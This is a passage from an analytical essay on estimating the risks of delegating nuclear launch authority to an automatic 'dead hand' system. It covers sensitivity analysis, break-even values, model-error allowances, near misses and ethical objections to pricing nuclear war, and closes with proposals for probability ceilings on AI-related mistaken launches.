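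| Cost of failed retaliation | 155 / 230 | 5,055 / 725 |
| Attacks a year | 155 / 230 | 5,055 / 725 |
| Mistaken launches by the dead hand | 600 / 163 | 600 / 1,400 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a believed false alarm | 506 / 185 | 1,545 / 1,175 |

The dead hand's total becomes the higher of the two in four of the ten cases. The rows for failed retaliation and the attack rate are identical because the formula multiplies those two inputs together, so the totals can't show which one was changed. Both totals change considerably in the last row, but the same arrangement still has the lower one.

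Analysts often draw such results as a tornado plot, a bar chart with the widest bar at the top. Each bar would show how much the gap between the two totals changes as one input varies. The bars for the attack rate and the cost of failed retaliation would each be $4.4 billion wide, while the bar for the leader's response would be only $50 million wide.

A factor of ten is a large change for some of these inputs and a small one for others. Gooen suggests that the attack rate was perhaps 1 in 1,000 a year at the height of the Cold War, ten times his figure for today. But the cost assigned to a single hypothetical war varied by a factor of 1,900, depending on whose deaths were counted and how. The width of a bar therefore reflects the analyst's choice of range as well as the importance of the input.

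### Finding the break-even values

An analyst can avoid choosing a range in advance by finding a break-even value, which means setting the two totals equal and solving for one input. HM Treasury calls the result a switching value and, in *The Green Book* (2026), asks for switching values as a minimum for any preferred option. In the book's imaginary project, the initial investment could rise from £2 million to £2.58 million before the net value fell to zero.

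With the published figures, the dead hand adds 0.0000024 mistaken launches a year and cuts the chance of failed retaliation by 44.5 percentage points. The two sides balance when

0.0000024 × D = a × 0.445 × F

At the published values, the left side is $120 million and the right side is $445 million. The two sides are equal when D is $445 million / 0.0000024, or about $185 trillion. The other values come from the same equation or from the probabilities used in it.

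| Assumption | Published value | The dead hand loses its advantage if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistaken launch | $50 trillion | above $185 trillion |
| Cost of failed retaliation | $10 trillion | below $2.7 trillion |
| Attacks per 100,000 years | 10 | below 2.7 |
| Chance that the dead hand fails when needed | 10% | above 75% |
| False detections of a nuclear explosion | 1 in 1,000 years | more than 1 in 278 years |
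| Chance that contact fails at the same time | 5% | above 18% |
| Chance that nobody stops it in time | 50% | (no possible value) |

A break-even value is useful only when there is something to compare it with. IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* describes how homeland security analysts calculate the lowest probability of an attack at which a measure is worth its cost, and decision makers then judge whether the real threat is higher. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis*, Willis and LaTourrette (2008) instead used a model to estimate the yearly loss from terrorism, then solved for the reduction in risk that an American border regulation would need to achieve.

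The attack rate in the launch calculation has some margin. Multiplying the superforecasters' estimate of nuclear catastrophe by the share that experts attributed to Russia and NATO gives about 11 in 100,000 a year. The dead hand breaks even if deliberate attacks on Russia make up about a quarter of that figure.

The estimated cost of a mistaken launch, D, is more open to challenge. Valuing 100 million American deaths at the Department of Transportation's rate came to $1,420 trillion, nearly eight times the break-even value. But an analyst who revalues D should also revalue F, the cost of a failed retaliation, because the equation depends only on their ratio. The dead hand comes out worse once a mistaken launch is more than 18.5 times as bad as a failed retaliation, and Gooen's ratio is 5. His $10 trillion for F represents defeat and occupation rather than deaths, so there is no reason for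 F to rise in proportion to D when deaths are assigned a higher value.

If failed retaliation adds no loss, the ratio is infinite and the dead hand costs $120 million a year more, no matter how often attacks occur. As the discussion of retaliation showed, someone who gives foreign lives equal weight may conclude that failed retaliation adds no loss, or even that it reduces the loss.

Multiplying by 5 per cent assumes that false detection and lost contact are independent, but a large earthquake or an accident at a weapons depot could set off the sensors and cut the lines at once. If one false detection in five had such a cause, the chance of lost contact during a false detection would exceed the 18 per cent figure, and that alone would reverse the result.

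In Delegation Risk Framework's *FAQ & Common Objections*, Gooen advises that the specific numbers matter less than a consistent method, regular updates and a bias towards overestimating risk. Consistency helps when the same error appears in both options, as with the locks, but the ranking here changes with F, and there is hardly any agreed method for estimating F. Overestimating risk doesn't help either, because exaggerating the risk of mistaken launches counts against the dead hand, while exaggerating the risk of failed retaliation counts in its favour.

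### The attack rate that the calculation holds fixed

Varying one input at a time and finding break-even values can test only the inputs that a calculation contains. Gooen uses the same attack rate for every country and leaves out the damage from the attack itself. These choices are reasonable only if the launch arrangement doesn't affect how often attacks occur. A dead hand is meant to make attacks rarer, but it could make them more common.

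If an attack would cost $50 trillion, the same as a mistaken launch, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected damage is $5 billion a year. A 10 per cent change in the attack rate changes that figure by $500 million, which is more than the $325 million gap between the two arrangements.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost, including the attack |
|---|---|
| United States | $5,600 million |
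| Soviet Union, same attack rate | $5,275 million |
| Soviet Union, attacks 10% rarer | $4,770 million |
| Soviet Union, attacks 10% more common | $5,780 million |

The dead hand loses its advantage if it raises the attack rate by more than 6.4 per cent. For someone who puts no value on retaliation, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the rate by at least 2.4 per cent. No survey or experiment described so far could distinguish a 6 per cent increase from a 2 per cent decrease.

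### Changing several assumptions together

Halving or doubling any one of the four inputs (the two losses, the attack rate and the number of added mistaken launches) does not reverse the result, because a single input would have to change by a factor of 3.7. But there are 16 ways to halve or double all four together, and in five of them the dead hand has the higher expected loss.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain this failure geometrically. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested lie within a sphere that just fits inside the cube and takes up about half its volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere takes up only a quarter of one per cent. Varying one input at a time is adequate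 if the model is linear, meaning each input adds a separate amount to the result, but a model that multiplies probabilities by damages isn't linear. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third still relied on varying one input at a time.

A Monte Carlo simulation, the method that produced the fault tree's results, avoids this problem by varying all the inputs at once. We can then count the share of draws in which each arrangement leads to the smaller loss.

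This example uses the same four inputs, with the published values as medians, and gives each a 90 per cent chance of lying within a factor of ten of its median in either direction. Each input follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply the value by equal amounts. In this simple case, an exact formula can replace a very long simulation. It gives the dead hand the lower expected loss in 68 per cent of draws.

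That percentage depends heavily on how much uncertainty the analyst allows in the inputs. The dead hand wins in 94 per cent of draws with ranges of a factor of two, but in 59 per cent with a factor of 100. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may understate their uncertainty to avoid an inconveniently vague answer, so readers need to see the input ranges before they can judge a result such as "94 per cent".

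The percentage doesn't determine which option to choose either, because someone who minimises expected cost needs the average difference. That average can favour an option that costs more in most draws if it saves enough in the others. With ranges of a factor of ten, the dead hand saves $2.3 billion a year on average, seven times the saving at the published values. Most of that saving comes from a few draws in which attacks are frequent and failed retaliation is extremely costly.

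### Which inputs matter most

A simulation also produces the data for ranking the inputs by their effect on the result. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) describes the common approach, which divides the variance of the result, a standard measure of its spread, among the inputs. A Sobol' index is the share of the variance that comes from one input by itself. A total index adds the share that the input produces in combination with others. These indices normally require independent inputs. If false alarms and attacks both become more likely in a crisis, they are not independent, and an analyst can use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide shared effects among the inputs involved.

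The inputs that contribute most to the variance of the answer may not be the ones that make the decision uncertain. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend ranking inputs by information value, which is how much the expected cost would fall, on average, if the analyst could learn an input's true value before choosing. They also suggest a simpler measure, the probability that learning the true value would change the choice.

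The next table applies these measures to the yearly saving from the dead hand, using the same simulation with ranges of a factor of ten.

| Input | Variance, alone | Variance, with combinations | Chance of changing the choice | Information value, a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate | 12% | 82% | 41% | $186 million |
| Cost of failed retaliation | 12% | 82% | 41% | $186 million |
| Cost of a mistaken launch | 1% | 6% | 5% | $186 million |
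| Added mistaken launches | 1% | 6% | 5% | $186 million |

The attack rate explains far more of the variance than the cost of a mistaken launch does, but the two have equal information value. Learning the true attack rate would often change the choice, saving only about $450 million a year on average when it did, while learning the cost of a mistaken launch would seldom change the choice but would then save about $3.6 billion. An analyst who dropped the bottom two rows because they explain little variance would miss the cases in which building the machine is a very expensive mistake.

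The figure for the leader's response to a false alarm has the opposite problem. In the corrected calculation, it multiplies a term of $35 billion, so it could account for much of the variance in either country's total. But it affects both totals equally, so its information value for this choice is zero. It would matter a great deal if the machine replaced the leader instead of serving as a backup.

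Straub and colleagues give an example in which an engineer chooses between three flood-type defences costing €13, €15 and €17 million. The middle one has the lowest expected total cost, but the strength of the cheapest has the highest information value, at €459,000, because the engineer would otherwise reject that defence and it might turn out to be good enough. For a dead hand, the equivalent is the reliability of the existing system. If the normal chain of command would fail after fewer than 13 per cent of attacks, rather than about half, the dead hand would do more harm than it prevented.

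Research can reduce uncertainty about the average rate of attack, but it can't reveal whether an attack will happen next year, although knowing that would be worth far more. The cost of failed retaliation is not quite either kind of uncertainty, because it depends partly on facts, such as whether retaliation would stop further strikes, and partly on a judgement about the worth of the people it would kill. The simulation above gives this cost a lognormal range, which never reaches zero, so it excludes the view that retaliation is worthless or harmful. It is better to run the calculation separately for each moral view than to average them. For someone who thinks retaliation is worthless or harmful, learning the attack rate is worth nothing, rather than $186 million, as long as the machine doesn't change that rate.

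## Judging how far the estimates can be trusted

Varying a calculation's inputs shows which ones matter, but it doesn't test whether the model itself is right. A reviewer also has to ask how likely the model is to be wrong and how large the risk would be if it were.

### A tiny risk and the chance of a mistake

For very small risks, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the calculated figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let c be the calculated risk, e the chance that the calculation is faulty, and t the true risk in that case. The probability to use is then

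c(1 − e) + et

Delegation Risk Framework puts the risk of a mistaken American launch at 2.1 in a million a year. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is faulty, and the true risk is then 1 per cent a year, the result is

0.0000021 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000 a year, some fifty times the claim. The second term supplies 98 per cent of it, so halving the calculated risk would lower the total by only 1 per cent. Other assumptions give these yearly risks:

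| Chance that the model is faulty | If the true risk is then 0.1% a year | If the true risk is then 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 1,000 |

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic, because 1 per cent is Hellman's estimate for full-scale nuclear war from any cause. But this model was faulty. Removing the safeguards that don't apply to a mistaken launch raised its rate to 0.0007 a year, seven times even the adjusted figure of 1 in 10,000.

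Ord and colleagues sort such faults into errors of calculation, model and theory. The misplaced decimal in the British total was a calculation error, and the misplaced code locks were a model error. A theory error would be in a more basic assumption, perhaps that leaders decide by weighing gains against losses. Experts make model errors even when they know the stakes. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

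Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments. As a rough guide, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Most of those errors were presumably harmless, so 11 per cent is too high a value for e.

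A faulty model could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. That matters little when the claim is 2.1 in a million, because almost any other value would be higher. For moderate risks the adjustment is small in either direction. If the fault tree's median of 0.9 per cent a year had a 10 per cent chance of being ten times too high, the adjusted figure would be 0.8 per cent. The adjustment lowers very high probabilities. If designers calculate that a dead hand will work 99.9 per cent of the time, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they are wrong and it works only half the time, its chance of failure is 0.6 per cent, six times what they calculated.

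The argument is weakest at t, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch if the safety analysis is wrong. This value is usually a guess, and setting it high enough can make a safe technology look dangerous. Ord and colleagues suggest working backwards from the risk that society will accept to the values of t and e, the chance that the analysis is wrong, that would satisfy it. In the earlier illustration, delegation was worthwhile only if it added fewer than one mistaken launch in 333,000 years. If the safety analysis has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, t must then be below 1 in 3,300 a year. The builders would have to show that the machine is at least that safe even if their own analysis is wrong. A second analysis with the same error rate would relax the requirement to about 3 per cent a year, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's.

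### Comparing estimates of different events

The fault tree's median is about 4,000 times the claimed 2.1 in a million, but the two figures cover different events. Barrett and colleagues count mistaken launches by either the United States or Russia, while the smaller figure covers only the United States and is labeled "unauthorized". Most of the difference comes from the misplaced locks and two-person rule.

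A reviewer can also check whether the estimate for a part exceeds the estimate for the whole. Mistaken launches are one route to nuclear war, so they can't be more likely than nuclear war from all causes. Yet the fault tree's mean for mistaken launches is 2 per cent a year, twice Hellman's central estimate for full-scale war and about eight times the median expert's figure for a nuclear catastrophe. Either most mistaken launches would lead to something much smaller than a full-scale war, or at least one of the estimates is wrong. Hellman's range reaches 3 per cent, so it is barely compatible with the fault tree's figure, but if both are right, false alarms are the main cause of nuclear war.

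Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence if they share authors, data or assumptions. Baum and colleagues built their 2018 model partly on the 2013 fault tree, which two of them had helped write, and partly on Hellman's earlier work. If someone now put numbers into the 2018 model and got 1 per cent a year, that would only weakly confirm the two earlier estimates.

### Missing routes and safeguards that interact

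A fault tree adds up the risk from only those routes to nuclear war that somebody has thought of. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study ordered by Congress, lists seven classes of route, and warns that even this list is incomplete: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (a third party draws others in), accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. The 2013 fault tree deals mainly with the misinformed class.

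Adding routes can distort judgment in the other direction. The committee cites an experiment in which people estimated deaths from unnatural causes in the United States. Those who estimated accidents, homicides and other causes separately gave a total about 70 per cent higher than those who estimated the whole at once. A longer tree may therefore produce a higher estimate without any new evidence.

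Safeguards can also cause accidents, a central argument of Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the same alarm into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

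Two days later, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters from Alaska went to escort it home. Because of the crisis alert, they carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of conventional ones. Hellman quotes Sagan's conclusion that the only remaining control on those weapons was "the discipline of the individual pilots". The alert made the forces more ready to respond to an attack, but it also removed a barrier against a mistake.

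In the Duluth case, the safeguard itself created the danger, which common-cause failure doesn't cover because it means one fault defeating several safeguards. Suppose a country makes one mistaken launch every 100,000 years, then adds an automatic check that stops nine out of ten such launches but causes a new one every 50,000 years. The total rises from 1 to 2.1 per 100,000 years. A tree that only multiplied the original rate by the check's one-in-ten chance of failing to stop a launch would show a tenfold improvement.

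### Do near misses show danger or safety?

The incidents Sagan describes all ended without a nuclear explosion, so a sceptic can cite them as evidence that the safeguards work. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war almost zero, and Sagan replied by pointing to the risks of accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation.

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to the toss of a coin that has always landed on tails. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge, the record is less reassuring than a count of tails suggests. His other example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire. Concorde's tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank.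 Anyone who studied those failures could have seen the danger before the fire and crash.

A near miss is evidence for both sides, because it shows that alarms occur and that people stop them. If leaders have faced n convincing false alarms in T years and launched on none, the alarm rate is n/T. The uniform prior puts the chance of a launch on each at 1/(n + 2), so the yearly rate of mistaken launches is

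n / [(n + 2)T]

For the 51 years since 1975, one such alarm gives an estimate of 0.65 per cent a year, four give 1.3 per cent and twenty give 1.8 per cent. Each newly discovered near miss raises the estimate by less than the one before, and the estimate stays below 2 per cent however many are found.

How close each incident came to nuclear war matters more, and the evidence on that is poor. During the Cuban crisis, American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo to the surface. Hellman considers 25 per cent a reasonable estimate of the chance that it would have fired the torpedo, since by one account the captain wanted to use it and another officer talked him out of it. Baum and colleagues cite a different account in which the submarine was never close to firing. Even if the first account is right, two officers' opinions are a very weak basis for estimating a probability.

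Old incidents may also be weak evidence about present systems. The National Academies committee notes that engineers may have fixed the causes, but that mistaken assumptions may have survived the repairs unnoticed. It advises analysts to treat near misses as statistical data only after checking that they still apply.

### Secret data and untested experts

Some of the best evidence takes decades to come out. According to Hellman, the public learned in 1992 that Soviet forces had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba during the crisis, and in 2002 that the submarine captain had reportedly ordered his nuclear torpedo armed. Even a careful analyst assessing the crisis in 1980 would have missed both.

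The US government does not seem to have better estimates in its classified files. For the second phase of its work, published as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the National Academies committee spent seven months in classified meetings and found few analyses of the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception was an assessment by US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. That assessment is qualitative, and its terms of reference exclude accidental launch and artificial intelligence, the two subjects that matter most for delegation. The committee wanted the command to share its general method more widely so that other experts could criticise it.

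With so little data, analysts rely on expert judgment. Scouras describes the 2005 Lugar survey, in which 79 experts estimated the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years. Their answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent, and only 18 experts chose the most common band, 1 to 9 per cent. The survey did not record their reasons. An average of these answers hides how much the experts disagreed.

Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The National Academies committee cites an experiment in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time. The ranges missed it 41 per cent of the time, and 23 per cent after a round of feedback. If nuclear experts were as overconfident as those people were after feedback, and their errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a stated range of a factor of ten either way should be a factor of almost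 90. Ranges that wide would bring the dead hand's share of wins in the earlier simulation closer to half.

One partial remedy is to test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, often ignoring some of the others. Another is to use skilled amateur forecasters, who often beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information. But both groups are tested on questions whose answers become known, such as next month's share prices, and nobody knows whether skill at those carries over to estimating the risk of nuclear war.

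### What risk analysis can do

The National Academies committee concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and that an overall estimate involves great uncertainty and has unclear relevance to policy. It was more positive about analyzing narrower questions, such as whether a communications link works as intended or how reliable a stockpile is. It also thought that good analysis can expose hidden assumptions and show what further information would help. But decisions also depend on values and attitudes to risk, so analysis alone can't settle them. Scouras, in *Reflections*, similarly finds that the available methods, from case studies to fault trees, are each useful but insufficient alone.

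The committee also said that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to a decision maker than an absolute figure, though analysts generally need an absolute figure to start from. For delegation, the comparison depends on the ratio of added mistaken launches to attacks. If an analyst overstates both rates tenfold, the choice between launch arrangements stays the same, but overstating only one can reverse that choice.

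### The case for rough estimates

Hellman thinks critics ask for more precision than the main decision needs. He starts with bounds that nobody would defend, 1 per cent a day and 1 in a million a year, and moves them inwards by factors of ten until the remaining values are hard to rule out. The National Academies committee thought the approach deserved further study but noted that it has had little testing.

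Hellman writes that a nuclear war risk of 1 in 100 million a year would be acceptable. At 1 per cent a year, a child born today would have a 57 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war within an 85-year lifetime. If the 1 per cent estimate were ten times too high, the chance would still be 8 per cent, which most people would find intolerable. An error of that size therefore doesn't change the conclusion that the present risk is too high, and the argument about faulty models hardly affects a figure as large as 1 per cent.

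A rough estimate can settle a question about delegation only if the margin is larger than the estimate's likely error. Replacing the leader with a machine that launches on every serious alarm would add mistaken launches at nearly 3,000 times the limit in the earlier illustration, and would still exceed that limit if the estimate were 100 times too high. But the published result in favour of the dead hand reverses if one input changes by a factor of 3.7, so an order-of-magnitude estimate is too rough to confirm it.

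Hellman considers finding and reducing risks at least as important as estimating the total. For example, Concorde's tyres deserved attention whatever the overall chance of a crash. The fault tree supports him, because its two sets of assumptions give very different totals but both rank moving submarines back above lowering alert levels. But that ranking covers only the risk of mistaken launches. Ranking remedies still requires a rough idea of the yearly risk of war because, as Hellman himself says, a measure that would be dangerous if that risk were 1 in a million might be highly desirable if it were 1 per cent.

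### A reviewer's checklist

1. Write down which event the estimate counts, for which countries and over what period. Compare it with estimates of wider events that include it.
2. Recalculate the result from the stated inputs. If the inputs are missing, don't use the result.
3. If the calculated risk is below about 1 in 10,000 a year, add an allowance for a faulty model and see whether the decision changes.
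4. List the routes to war that the model leaves out. For each safeguard, ask what it could set off as well as what it could stop.
5. Find out whether supporting estimates share data, authors or assumptions.
6. Ask how the analyst chose the experts, whether anyone has tested their forecasts, and what happens if their ranges are too narrow.
7. Compare the likely error with the margin between the options. If the error is larger, report that the analysis doesn't settle the choice.

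## Objections to pricing nuclear war, and decision rules without a price

Some critics object to putting any price on nuclear war and would reject a cost comparison of launch arrangements even if every probability in it were right. A government that agrees with them still has to choose a launch arrangement, so it needs a decision rule that doesn't use a price.

### Losses that money can't replace

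In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argued that lives, health and nature have no meaningful price, and that inventing one makes serious harms look like ordinary expenses. Nuclear war is an extreme case because money is useful for what it can buy, and a large enough war might leave little to buy.

The usual reply is that every choice implies a trade-off. A government that declines to spend $10 billion on a safer arrangement has decided that the extra safety isn't worth $10 billion, even if nobody wrote down a value for the lives at risk. The choice still implies a trade-off when money is left out. By the figures in Delegation Risk Framework, a government that builds the dead hand to minimise its losses is treating a mistaken launch as less than 18.5 times as bad as a failed retaliation.

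This reply shows that governments make trade-offs, but not that the implied prices mean much. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) describes an experiment in which people said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives when 15,000 people were at risk, and 100,000 when 290,000 were. The implied value of a life was $1,111 in the smaller group and $100 in the larger one. It is hard to believe that people thought a life was worth about 90% less because more people were at risk.

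The objection is strongest when a price lets an analyst trade nuclear risk for unrelated savings. Counting only American deaths, one additional mistaken launch every 100,000 years came to $14.2 billion a year. At that price, a machine that added this risk but saved $15 billion a year on conventional forces would be worth adopting. An analyst can avoid this trade by comparing launch arrangements in deaths or probabilities, and using money only to choose between ways of improving safety.

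### People who never agreed to the risk

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life partly from the wages people accept for dangerous work. A roofer has at least some choice about taking the risk and is paid for it, unlike a farmer in a neutral country who would starve after a nuclear war.

An economist might propose that the state compensate people abroad in advance for the added risk, but no state has offered to, and some people would refuse at any price. In the earlier example, the war kills 1 billion people through famine in countries that nobody attacked. If delegation adds one such war every 100,000 years, and about 7.5 billion people live in those countries, each person's annual risk of death rises by 1 in 750,000. At the OECD's value for poorer countries, fair compensation would be about $1.30 per person each year, or $10 billion a year in all.

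A dead hand that prevented wars would also protect people abroad, but the gains may go almost entirely to the state that builds it. In the earlier table of invented probabilities, delegation that made attacks 10 per cent rarer lowered the state's annual cost from 570 units to 554.5. The combined rate of attacks and mistaken launches stayed at 11 per 100,000 years, so a neutral country would be no less likely to suffer the effects of a nuclear war. The wars would also be worse on average, because retaliation would follow 95 per cent of attacks instead of 80 per cent.

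Strictly requiring consent would rule out every nuclear launch arrangement, including the present ones. Some people would welcome that result. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, argue for abolition on the different ground that states will eventually use nuclear weapons if they keep them. For a government that intends to keep its weapons, the consent objection is still a good reason to count foreign deaths fully and report them separately.

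### Who decides and who answers for it

Totals such as $600 million and $275 million a year don't show who chose the figures behind them or who would be responsible for a mistake. With a dead hand, engineers would set the sensor thresholds, a minister would approve them and a leader would arm the system, perhaps years later. After a mistaken launch, each could blame the others or the machine. The Common Dreams opinion piece *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* suggests that some leaders might find this attractive, because letting AI decide could spare them the judgement of history.

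The best reply is that a law can assign responsibility, so the calculation doesn't have to. The law could require a named official to sign the thresholds, and the leader to sign each order to arm the system. These signatures might leave a clearer record than a five-minute phone call about an incoming attack. But there may be no courts or voters left to hold anyone responsible after a nuclear war, so others would have to examine those decisions beforehand. They could do that only if the government gave them the separate estimates, including the weight it put on foreign lives, rather than just the total.

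### Large numbers and numbed feelings

Slovic's best-known objection to relying on large numbers is that people's feelings weaken as the number of victims grows, an effect called psychic numbing. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton documented it among aid workers after the atomic bombings of Japan. Slovic argues that if all lives have equal value, the importance of saving them should rise in proportion to their number, or even faster when an entire population might die out. But people care intensely about a single life, hardly notice the difference between 87 lives and 88, and sometimes care less about a group than about one person. In an Israeli experiment, people gave more to help one sick child than to help eight, although the sum needed was the same.

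Slovic cites a larger example from military planning, Daniel Ellsberg's account of the American nuclear war plan. The plan's expected death toll rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. It rose because planners had replaced atomic bombs with much larger hydrogen bombs and kept essentially the same kinds of targets, not because anyone had decided that killing more people was necessary.

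In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic and four other researchers tested some of these effects on 2,957 American adults. The participants read about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States would win, but with up to 40,000 more American soldiers killed. They could continue the ground war or drop a nuclear bomb, which would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in one version and 2 million in another. In most versions, the bomb would prevent all further American deaths. Participants supported the bomb more when it would cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it would cut them from 20,000 to 12,000. Saving 8,000 soldiers seemed less important to them when the total at risk was larger.

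The participants later saw both bombs alongside the ground war. Some who had been appalled by a strike that killed thousands came to support it as a lesser evil once they could compare it with one that killed millions. The participants were paid to choose online in an imaginary war, so the experiment can't show how a president would behave. But the same effect could occur when officials compare launch arrangements in a table. A dead hand at $275 million a year looks acceptable beside a present system at $600 million, and might look worse beside a plan for more submarines. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente report a related effect. Many people choose not to launch when that option is listed, but most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't.

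In October 2026, Slovic and Lin warned that current AI systems could amplify such blind spots in a crisis. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2018), they had described another reason decision-makers can overlook deaths. People find it hard to weigh security against foreign lives, so they concentrate on whichever goal is easier to justify, usually security. Leaders may therefore forget to consider the lives of foreign civilians rather than consciously reject them.

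These findings support doing the arithmetic. In a sum, 100 million deaths count as 100 million times one death, which is how Slovic thinks people should value them but usually don't. Readers of a written calculation can also see if it leaves out the foreign dead. In 2018, Slovic and Lin recommended formal decision analysis as one remedy, along with more time and more than one decision maker. Delegation could allow more time, since a government would set the machine's rules over months rather than minutes, but the government would have to set them without knowing the circumstances in which the machine would act.

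Putting a price on nuclear war can't make anyone feel the loss, and $17,040 trillion has no more emotional effect than $1,420 trillion. In 1981 the lawyer Roger Fisher proposed implanting the launch code near a volunteer's heart, so that a president would have to kill one person before killing millions. Some people objected that this would distort the president's judgement, or that the president might never retaliate. A leader who arms a dead hand is even further from the killing than one who orders a launch, because nobody dies on the day the system is armed.

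### A ceiling on the probability of a mistaken launch

A government could instead set a maximum probability of a mistaken launch and reject any arrangement that exceeds it. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) takes this idea from the safety rules for nuclear power. American regulators once mainly prescribed equipment, such as backup systems for accidents they had foreseen. In 1975 a government study used fault trees and event trees to estimate how often reactors would have accidents, and by 1986 the regulators had set a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

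A target of this kind specifies a result and leaves the method open. The regulators give the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or automatically. Saltini and Pan suggest that the United States and China, and later other nuclear states, agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear war. These states could then adopt measurable limits, such as fewer than one accidental launch in 10 million years. The limit would apply to the whole system, including the people in it.

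To check whether a system meets the limit, Saltini and Pan propose an event tree, which traces an initial failure through each safeguard that might stop it. In their example, an AI system reports a threat that doesn't exist. Other systems may correct the data automatically, and operators may check it against the original warning data. If both safeguards fail, the false threat moves up the chain of command and becomes the basis for a recommendation to strike. Saltini and Pan give no numbers, so the table uses invented ones. It also adds the leader's decision.

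| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI reports an attack that isn't happening | once in 10 years |
| Other systems don't correct it | 1 in 1,000 |
| Operators don't catch it | 1 in 100 |
| The leader launches | 1 in 3 |
| **Mistaken launch from this cause** | **once in 3 million years** |

The risk from this cause alone is about three times the ceiling, and a full analysis would add the risk from every other cause. The state would then have to remove the AI from that task or strengthen the safeguards.

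Saltini and Pan's case against relying on a human in the loop concerns the third step. If the operators trust the AI so much that they miss half of its errors, the calculated rate rises to one mistaken launch in 60,000 years, even with the same people in the loop. Operators who distrust the AI can also cause harm by hesitating when speed matters. A promise to keep a human involved limits neither failure, and Saltini and Pan think it creates a false sense of security. In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, the computing lecturer Simon Thorne describes an experiment in which non-specialists couldn't tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise. In the 2026 incident with the Chinese ship, the analyst missed the chatbot's error and other officials caught it.

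Someone has to decide how high a ceiling on risk should be, so a ceiling doesn't seem to avoid valuing lives. A 1957 report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, made that decision openly by requiring that accidental nuclear explosions kill no more Americans in an average year than natural disasters did. An article on the website of the Federation of American Scientists applies the same standard to full-scale nuclear war and gets a limit of about one war in 200,000 years. It estimates the actual risk to be at least 100 times higher.

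Saltini and Pan's limit is 50 times stricter than that, but it is still lenient compared with the rule for reactors. If a large release would eventually kill 10,000 people, the regulators' target allows an expected 0.01 deaths a year for each reactor. If a mistaken launch would kill 1.2 billion people, a limit of one in 10 million years allows 120 expected deaths a year. The launch limit allows accidents only a tenth as often as the target for one reactor, but 12,000 times as many expected deaths.

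Present systems probably don't come close to meeting the limit. The fault tree's median for the United States and Russia, 0.9 per cent a year, is 90,000 times the limit. A strict ceiling could therefore block a system that reduces the risk but still exceeds the limit. The corrected calculation for the United States gave one mistaken launch in about 1,400 years. A machine that could only veto launches, and stopped nine out of ten mistaken ones, would reduce that to one in 14,000 years, which is still 700 times the limit. This machine would meet Saltini and Pan's broader goal that AI shouldn't increase the risk.

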